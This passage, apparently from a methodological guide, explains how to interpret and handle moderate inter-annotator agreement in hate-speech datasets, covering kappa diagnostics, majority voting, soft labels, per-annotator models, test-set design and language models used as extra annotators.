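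The next step is to compute pairwise kappas, which show whether one annotator disagrees with the others more than they disagree among themselves. In another of Artstein's examples, annotator E had alphas of 0.59 to 0.70 with the other four, who had alphas of 0.70 to 0.80 among themselves. Artstein warns that this does not make E the worse annotator. He cites a study in which people with medical training took phrases such as "possible early pneumonia" to mean a higher likelihood than lay people did, and the trained readers were probably closer to what the doctors meant. Similarly, a hate-speech annotator who disagrees with the rest of the team may be the only one who recognises a new slur.

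The direction of disagreements can also show that annotators have different thresholds, which a single kappa cannot show. For the Winnipeg patients in Landis and Koch, the Winnipeg neurologist chose "certain" where the New Orleans neurologist chose "probable" 33 times, and the reverse happened only 5 times. Random errors would rarely be so lopsided, so the two neurologists had different thresholds.

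Reidsma and Carletta suggest a more general test, which checks whether two annotators' labels are statistically related on the posts they dispute. It suits schemes with many labels. The test is useless with only two, because on every disputed post one annotator has chosen "hateful" and the other "not hateful". It is then better to count how often each annotator chose "hateful" on the disputed posts.

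### Collecting new evidence

With only one round of votes, you can't tell slips from stable differences of opinion, so the project also needs repeat labels. Each annotator could relabel 200 posts at least two weeks after first seeing them, with new posts mixed in so that the repeats don't stand out. For a team of three, that is 600 repeat labels, or about six hours of work in total at 100 posts an hour.

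Posts that a classifier ranks as possibly abusive are a better choice for relabelling than random tweets or posts that annotators disputed in the first round. Annotators would repeat "neutral" on nearly all random tweets, and disputed posts would make everyone look less consistent than they are. It is also better to calculate agreement between annotators and within each annotator on the same set of posts.

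The posts then fall into the three groups that Abercrombie and colleagues describe. If annotators agree with themselves and with each other, the post is straightforward. If they are consistent but disagree with each other, the post is subjective, or they have learned the rule differently. If they also contradict themselves, the post is ambiguous or difficult. In the bilingual study, annotators' agreement with themselves and with each other correlated at 0.62 across posts, so people tended to contradict themselves on the same posts they disagreed about.

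Finally, somebody has to read a sample of disputed posts from each pattern of votes. The annotators should write down their reasons before discussing them, since outsiders may guess wrong. Even CREHate's researchers at first agreed only moderately on the reasons for its disputes. Giving disputed posts to more annotators also helps. If five new annotators turn a two-to-one split into seven to one, the lone vote was probably a slip, but if they turn it into four to four, the post is hard to label.

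The team should read the disputed posts while it still has the text. The audit's public archive contains tweet IDs instead of tweets, and 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared from Twitter within five months, so outsiders can no longer retrieve all the disputed posts.

### Choosing a remedy

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator contradicts themselves on posts that others find clear | Slips or fatigue | Shorter sessions, and relabelling of the affected batches |
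| One annotator differs from the rest, mostly in one direction | A different threshold | Check whose reading fits the rule, then retrain and relabel |
| Annotators are self-consistent but split over the same two labels | A gap in the guidelines, or a difference of view | Write a rule if the labelling is prescriptive, or keep the votes as data if it is descriptive |
| Annotators contradict themselves and each other, mainly on replies or posts with images | Missing context | Show the conversation or image, or add a "cannot tell" option |
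| The same happens even with full context | Ambiguous posts | Keep the split votes |
| Agreement is low for only one dialect or topic | Missing local knowledge | Add an annotator who has it |

When several of these patterns occur together, slips and missing context are worth fixing first, because they can make a good rule look unclear.

When two labels are hard to separate, Artstein recommends rewriting the guidelines and testing the new scheme instead of merging the labels afterwards, because the available options influence what annotators choose. Merging "hateful" and "offensive" would also remove a distinction that a project needs if it enforces a policy like Twitter's. Any new rule needs a test on new posts, since annotators who have just discussed the old posts will agree on them anyway.

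Collecting more votes per post makes the majority label more stable but leaves the expected value of kappa unchanged, because kappa is an average over pairs of annotators. In the bilingual study, individual annotators gave the same label again 74.5% of the time, while the majority label of all 22 annotators stayed the same on 88.4% of posts.

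## Turning moderately agreed labels into training data

Kappa measures agreement between individual annotators, but most classifiers learn from labels that combine several annotators' votes. Combined labels are usually more reliable than single ones, so training data with a kappa of 0.50 can still be fairly good. But some errors remain however many annotators vote, so data with the same kappa can also be bad.

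### What voting repairs

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, predicts how reliable the average of several scores will be. If r is the reliability of one annotator's score and k annotators score each post, the reliability of their average is:

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The formula treats each annotator's score for a post as the sum of a level that all annotators share and that annotator's own error. Averaging k scores leaves the shared level unchanged and, if the errors are independent, divides the error variance by k. For a binary label such as hateful or not hateful, Fleiss' kappa can be used in place of r.

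| Kappa | Average of three annotators | Average of five | Annotators needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 3 |

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a list of 353 word pairs that people rate for similarity from 1 to 10. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 between single ratings from the two sets and 0.940 between the averages of 13 ratings, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. They recommend reporting both figures, since the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the finished data.

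However, the formula is for averaged ratings, and most hate-speech projects take a majority vote. Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient for the reliability of majority labels, so the values in the table only approximate it.

The approximation can be much too optimistic. Suppose a small share of posts are borderline, each annotator flags half of them at random, and nobody flags anything else. Kappa between single annotators is then about 0.50. The majority of three annotators also flags each borderline post half the time, so kappa between the majority labels of two such teams would still be about 0.50, not the 0.75 that the approximation gives. Voting helps only on posts where most annotators would choose the right label.

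### Two teams with the same kappa

Kappa also doesn't determine how many errors the majority labels contain, or what kind. Two hypothetical teams each label 10,000 posts, of which 500 are truly hateful. The cautious team's annotators miss many hateful posts but rarely flag others, while those on the eager team catch nearly all the hateful posts but also flag many that aren't hateful. All the annotators make their errors independently.

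| | Cautious team | Eager team |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts each annotator catches | 70% | 95% |
| Other posts each annotator wrongly flags | 2% | 5.5% |
| Category kappa for hateful | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Precision of the majority labels | 97% | 86% |
| Recall of the majority labels | 78% | 99% |
| Hateful posts the majority misses | 108 | 4 |
| Posts the majority wrongly labels hateful | 11 | 83 |

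The recall is the chance that all three annotators catch a hateful post plus the chance that exactly two do. For the cautious team, that is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If each team were paired with a second team that had the same labelling tendencies, kappa between the two teams' majority labels would be 0.75 for the cautious team and 0.84 for the eager one. The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.69 for both, which is too low here.

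A split vote also means something different in each team.

| Hateful votes | Cautious team: posts | Truly hateful | Eager team: posts | Truly hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 172 | nearly all | 430 | nearly all |
| 2 of 3 | 232 | 95% | 149 | 45% |
| 1 of 3 | 642 | 15% | 1,403 | 0.3% |

When two of three annotators flag a post as hateful, they are almost always right if the team is cautious about flagging, but wrong more often than not if it is eager to flag. A cautious team should therefore have someone reread the posts with one hateful vote, while an eager team should have someone reread the posts with two.

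A project can use these counts to tell which team it resembles. If all three annotators make independent errors at the same rates, the project can estimate from the counts alone the share of posts that are hateful, the share of those that annotators catch and the share of other posts they wrongly flag. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a more general method that estimates the true labels while allowing for annotators' errors. Real errors are seldom fully independent, because a post that confuses one annotator often confuses the others, so an expert should check the estimates against a few hundred posts.

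### How many hateful tweets a vote would have missed in the audit

The audit's annotators seem to have been more like the cautious team. Tonneau and colleagues report the original votes for 423 tweets whose final label, after the first author's review, was hateful. All three annotators had flagged 103 of them, two had flagged 151, and only one had flagged 169. A majority vote would have missed that last group, which is 40% of the 423 tweets.

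If the final labels are correct and every annotator recognised each hateful tweet with the same probability, that probability was about 56%. In that case, about 8% of hateful tweets got no hateful votes, so they never went to review. The true share of hateful tweets missed this way is probably higher, because the votes are more spread out than this model predicts, which suggests that some tweets were much harder to recognise than others.

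These counts also give a rough idea of the missing category kappa for hateful. When one annotator flagged one of the 423 tweets as hateful, another did too 59% of the time. The category kappa was probably below 0.59, because the counts leave out tweets whose hateful votes the first author rejected, and many of those tweets presumably had only one such vote.

### Errors that voting preserves

Voting can make a shared mistake more common. If each annotator has an 80% chance of marking a sexist attack as merely offensive, the majority of three will do so 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94% of the time. The same happens with any error that annotators make more than half the time. The predicted reliability would also rise, because the Spearman–Brown formula does not distinguish shared errors from correct agreement.

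Reidsma and Carletta simulated how both kinds of error affect a classifier. They generated 3,000 examples, each with one feature and one of five about equally common labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate annotators with kappas between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples and tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once with the corrupted labels and once with the true ones.

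When the simulated annotators made random errors, the network still learned the real pattern, so testing it on the corrupted labels underestimated its performance on the true ones. When the annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels contained the same error, so at low kappas they made the network look better than it was.

The kappa below which scores became misleadingly high depended on how well the feature predicted the label. With a very strong relationship, that kappa was about 0.55, but with a weak one, scores could be misleadingly high even above 0.8. These exact values won't carry over to hate-speech data because it has far more features and much rarer labels. But a kappa of 0.50 is low enough that systematic error is worth checking for before trusting a good test score.

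The best check is for an expert to read separate samples of posts for each target group, including unanimous posts as well as disputed ones. If unanimous "offensive" labels on posts about women are often wrong, the team needs to change the labelling rule or the annotators' training and relabel those posts. Reidsma and Carletta also suggest repeating their simulation with the kind and amount of error that a team suspects in its own data.

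### Adding votes or asking an expert

If a classifier has to enforce one written policy, every disputed post should get the label that the policy requires. Extra votes are a cheap way to get closer to that if annotators' errors are mostly independent. With two labels, two more votes can't overturn a unanimous vote of three, so adding them only to split posts gives the same majority labels as having five people label everything.

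The cautious team would need 1,748 extra votes, compared with 20,000 if every post got two more votes. Its recall would rise from 78% to 84%, and its precision would be almost 100%. The eager team would need 3,104 extra votes, which would raise its precision from 86% to 97%.

Extra votes help the cautious team less because many of its errors are hateful posts that most annotators overlook. An expert would need to review 1,046 posts to cover every one with at least one hateful vote, and recall would be 97% if the expert was always right. This strongly supports the kind of review the audit used. But real experts make mistakes, and one person's mistakes are likely to follow a pattern, so a second expert should independently check a sample.

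Neither pooled votes nor a single expert suits a classifier that has to reflect several national norms. If Kenyan and American annotators apply different standards, pooling their votes favours the larger group's standard, and a single expert replaces both standards with a third. Such a classifier therefore needs separate votes or expert decisions for each country.

### Dropping disputed posts or keeping both labels

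Removing disputed posts from the training data leaves cleaner labels. Grigor and colleagues compared this approach with two alternatives on their English, Italian and Slovenian data. They fine-tuned the multilingual language model XLM-R on three versions of the data and tested each resulting model on evaluation sets that still contained the disputed posts.

| Training data | Average weighted F1 | F1 for violent posts: English | Italian | Slovenian |
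|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both annotators' labels for every post | 80.8 | 27.8 | 45.0 | 24.8 |
| Both labels for disputed posts, one for the rest | 78.9 | 24.5 | 39.9 | 23.8 |
| Only posts on which annotators agreed | 81.2 | 27.3 | 38.8 | 15.5 |

Dropping disputed posts gave a slightly higher weighted F1 overall, but that score mostly reflects the common "acceptable" label. On violent posts, keeping both labels did better in all three languages, by more than nine points in Slovenian.

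The label counts may explain this result. Dropping the disputed posts removed about 22% of all posts, but 40% of the "violent" labels and only 16% of the "acceptable" ones, so the classifier lost a large share of its examples of the rarest category. The comparison isn't entirely fair, as Grigor and colleagues acknowledge, because the model that saw every label twice also trained for longer on the same posts.

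The middle option did worst. It gives disputed posts twice the weight of clear ones for no good reason. Dropping posts makes most sense for those that nobody can judge, such as a reply whose target is unknowable, and only after checking that this doesn't remove most of the hateful posts.

### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the split of votes as the training target. For a post with two hateful votes and one offensive vote, the target is 2/3 hateful and 1/3 offensive. The classifier's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is:

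−Σⱼ tⱼ log pⱼ

Here tⱼ is the target share for label j and pⱼ is the probability the classifier gives it. For a single post, the loss is smallest when pⱼ equals tⱼ, so the classifier learns to predict how annotators would split. Training on both labels of a disputed post, as Grigor and colleagues did, has almost the same effect as a 50–50 soft label.

Using the share of votes as a soft label suits descriptive labelling very well, because the researchers want to know how annotators split. Under a written policy, a soft label should instead be the probability that the post breaks the policy, and the share of votes can be a poor estimate of that. For a post with two hateful votes out of three, the share is 0.67, but in the earlier example the right value is 0.95 for the cautious team and 0.45 for the eager one. For a post with one hateful vote, the share is 0.33, and the right values are 0.15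 for the cautious team and 0.003 for the eager one. A project with a single policy should therefore estimate its annotators' error rates first and calculate each post's soft label from them.

Soft labels don't remove systematic error. If all three annotators mark a sexist attack as offensive, its soft label is 100% offensive.

### One output for each annotator

A classifier can also learn to predict each annotator's label separately. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tried this on the Gab Hate Corpus, where 18 annotators had made 86,529 judgements. Their classifier used one shared language model, BERT, with a separate final layer for each annotator, and took the majority of the 18 predictions to get a single label.

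They compared this "multitask" model with a standard classifier that learned from majority labels, and with an ensemble of 18 completely separate models.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| Ensemble of separate models | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model, one output per annotator | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

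All scores measure how well the models predicted the majority label. The gain of about two points is modest, and the multitask model missed more of the posts that the majority had labelled hateful. A team that cares most about recall might still prefer the standard classifier, or could require fewer predicted votes for the multitask model to label a post hateful.

The predicted votes also show which posts are likely to divide annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measured the variance of the 18 predictions, which is 0 if they are unanimous and 0.25 if they split evenly. The variance averaged 0.049 when the majority prediction was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong. A platform could send posts with a high variance to a human moderator.

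This approach needs enough labels from each annotator. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit posts with 82 annotators, the multitask model beat the standard one on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 posts, and some had never used a particular emotion label. With labels from only the 53 annotators who had labelled more than 1,000 posts, the multitask model did better on four of the six emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

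There is little reason to reproduce each annotator's misreadings under a single policy, although the predicted disagreement can still help with routing. The method is more attractive when norms differ between countries, because each output could represent a country instead of an individual, and a platform would use the Kenyan output in Kenya. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest adapting one model to different cultures in this way but did not test it.

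### Clusters of like-minded annotators

If many annotators have labelled only a few posts each, a project can group those who tend to agree. Belay and colleagues did this with 40 datasets on hate speech, sentiment and emotion in 18 languages. A clustering algorithm grouped annotators whose pairwise kappas were high. The number of clusters was usually three, the minimum number of votes per post. They then treated each cluster's majority label as the label of one "annotator" in a model like the one above.

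Across the 13 hate-speech datasets, the average macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for each label) was 61.2 for classifiers trained on majority labels and 73.9 for the multitask version. The gain is large partly because two of the majority-label classifiers seem to have failed altogether. The isiZulu one scored 21.0 and the English one 47.4, about what a classifier would get by giving every post the same label. Without those two languages, the averages are 66.1 and 72.5, so the gain is half as large.

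Only six of the 13 datasets needed clustering. In the other seven, the same few people had labelled everything, so each person counted as a cluster. On the six clustered datasets, the multitask model averaged 72.1 with clusters and 71.5 with one output per annotator. Clusters therefore seem to help mainly by needing fewer outputs and less data per annotator. Most of the improvement came from not merging the votes before training.

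All these scores also use majority labels as the truth, so they can't show whether a model has preserved minority views. Clusters may reflect something other than shared values. Annotators who all misunderstood the same rule would be clustered together, and under a single policy the right response is to retrain those annotators. For national norms, grouping annotators by their known country is better than clustering them, unless the clusters turn out to cut across countries.

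### Test data should keep the disputed posts

Dropping disputed posts does more damage in test data than in training data, because it removes the posts a classifier is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of unanimous posts and 60% of disputed ones, and a fifth of posts are disputed. Its accuracy is 88% on all posts but 95% if the disputed ones are dropped. In the audit, limiting the test set to unanimous tweets would have removed 320 of the 423 hateful tweets with known votes.

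Every score depends on the test labels, so they should get more votes and more expert time than the training labels. A project should report scores for unanimous and disputed posts separately. If reviewers still can't decide on some posts, the project can compare the classifier's predictions with the split of votes instead of forcing a single label.

The test posts should also have a realistic mix of labels. A classifier that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 2% of others has a precision of 98% if half the posts are hateful, but only 10% if 0.29% are, which was the audit's average. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues tested existing hate-speech detectors on three kinds of data. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A detector that ranks posts at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful posts. The detectors'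 average precision was 87.2% on purpose-written test sentences, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Part of the gap is due to the rarity of hate in random tweets, but detectors used on a platform also have to find rare hateful posts.

### Agreement is not a strict ceiling

Researchers often assume that a classifier's performance cannot exceed the agreement between annotators. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of 13 languages, proposed this agreement as an approximate upper bound. Its classifier did barely better than chance in Albanian and Spanish, but its performance was very close to the agreement between annotators in those languages.

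Across the 12 African-language hate-speech datasets that Belay and colleagues used, the multitask model's macro-F1 tended to be higher where kappa was higher (correlation 0.67). When annotators are inconsistent, the classifier has less to learn from and the test labels contain more errors.

A good classifier can agree with an annotator more than a second annotator does, because it doesn't add a second person's random errors. In the cautious team, one annotator has an F1 of 0.46 against another. A perfect classifier would have an F1 of 0.67 against the same annotator and 0.87 against the majority labels. The highest possible correlation between one annotator's labels and predictions made from the post alone is the square root of kappa, or about 0.71 if kappa is 0.50.

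Grigor and colleagues also describe agreement between annotators as a limit on model performance, yet one of their Italian models slightly exceeded it. Ordinal alpha was 0.583 between the model and the annotators, compared with 0.570 between the annotators. The English and Slovenian models scored just below the agreement between annotators.

A classifier can also beat the supposed ceiling just by learning one team's habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports models that exceeded the usual agreement between experts on a set of brain recordings. According to the paper, this happened because a single team had labelled the recordings, so a model could learn to reproduce its judgement. On a related dataset where this effect should be smaller, the models only approached the upper end of the 82–88% agreement found in earlier studies. The audit shares the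 first dataset's weakness, because in each language the same three people labelled every tweet. Anyone who trains a classifier on some of those tweets should test it on labels from a different team.

### What limited the classifiers in the audit

Tonneau and colleagues tested publicly available detectors on the audit's random tweets without further training. Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores text for toxicity and attacks on identity, performed best in all eight languages.

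| Language | Fleiss' kappa, three labels | Best average precision for hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| German | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| French | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| English | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.28 |

No detector could find most of the hate without also flagging many other tweets. On average, 38% of the highest-scoring 0.5% of tweets were offensive but not hateful. Others quoted hate speech or depended on context. Tonneau and colleagues argue that better data and models may help, but that performance "remains bounded" by ambiguity at the edge of hate speech, where human annotators agree only moderately.

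Ambiguity must set some limit on detection, but it does not explain the differences in the table. Turkish has the highest kappa and by far the worst detection, while Spanish has the lowest kappa and the second-best detection. The two columns have a correlation of −0.42, which could easily be chance with only eight languages. A simpler explanation for the Turkish result is that Perspective API does not officially support Turkish. The three-way kappas are also a poor measure of agreement on hate itself. A fairer test of the limit would be to train a classifier on the audit's own definition and compare its errors with those of an additional human annotator.

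The same detectors were much better at ranking tweets than at classifying them as hateful or not. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. About 4.5% of the tweets in that top group would therefore be hateful, compared with 0.29% overall, so annotators labelling that group for training data would find about 16 times as many hateful tweets per hour. A project should still add a random sample, or it will collect only the kinds of hate that existing detectors recognise.

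### Language models as extra annotators

Large language models can label posts in many languages very cheaply, but one used as a fourth annotator may wrongly flag many posts as hateful. Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, a short definition of hate speech and asked it to classify each tweet in the audit. It found most of the hateful tweets, but its precision was very low.

The prompt may explain some of that low precision. It included age, disability and caste among the protected characteristics and counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the audit's definition required incitement or a direct attack. The prompt also had no worked examples, and a short definition had not been enough for Röttger and colleagues' human annotators either. Newer models, or the same model with the annotators' full codebook, might do much better.

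Performance can also vary a lot between languages. In HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B, neither trained for the task. On sentences written for testing, both had an average precision between 76% and 89% in all six languages. On real tweets, Llama's average precision ranged from 1.2% in Arabic to 7.3% in French. A model that does well on clear examples in every language may therefore still label ordinary posts poorly in some of them.

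Local knowledge seems to help models as it helps people. *Explain the Flag* combined language models with lists of derogatory terms in English, French and Greek that explain when each term is insulting and when it is harmless. The Greek word for "sister", for example, can be a slur for a gay man. In a human evaluation, this system was more accurate than language models alone. The researchers selected the test posts to be about half hateful, so the result is weak evidence of the system's precision on a random sample.

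A model's vote also lacks the independence that majority voting requires. Running the same model three times can average out some of its randomness but not its systematic errors, and different models may share those errors because they were trained on similar data. If a model and two annotators all mistake quotations for attacks, the model's vote adds to the majority for the wrong label. Before counting a model's votes, a project should compare them with expert labels on at least a hundred or so hateful posts in each language.

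Models are safer when used to find posts for people to reread. A model with high recall and low precision could find some of the hateful tweets that all three annotators missed, and a person would then decide on each post.

A project that uses a model to help review its labels should calculate kappa before that review, because the model's suggestions, like discussion between annotators, can raise it. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), which labelled benchmark questions in five northern European languages, used GPT-5.2 to flag possible problems for its annotators to review, and reported agreement on the labels from before that review. The suggestions also make the model look better in any later test against the revised labels, because the model helped to write them.

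### Choosing what to do

How to treat the labels depends on the category kappa for "hateful", the main source of disagreement, and how the classifier will be used. The ranges below are rough working values, and a project where errors would have serious consequences should use stricter ones.

| Category kappa for hateful | Main source of disagreement | Use | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 0.65 | Independent slips | One written policy | Use majority labels, and have an expert check samples of split and unanimous posts |
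| About 0.40 to 0.65 | Independent slips | One written policy | Add two votes to split posts, or have an expert review every post with a hateful vote |
| Below about 0.40 | Unclear rules | One written policy | Rewrite the rules and relabel before training |
| Any | A habit that annotators share | One written policy | Correct the rule or training and relabel the affected posts, since more votes will not help |
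| Any | Missing context or ambiguity | One written policy | Use soft labels that reflect estimated error rates, and send similar posts to human moderators |
| Similar within each country, lower between countries | Different national standards | Several national norms | Keep each country's votes separate and train one output per country |
| Any | Stable differences of opinion | Predicting how people will react | Use soft labels, one output per annotator, or clusters if annotators have few labels each |
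| Any | Any | Test data | Keep disputed posts, improve their labels with more votes or expert review, and report their scores separately |
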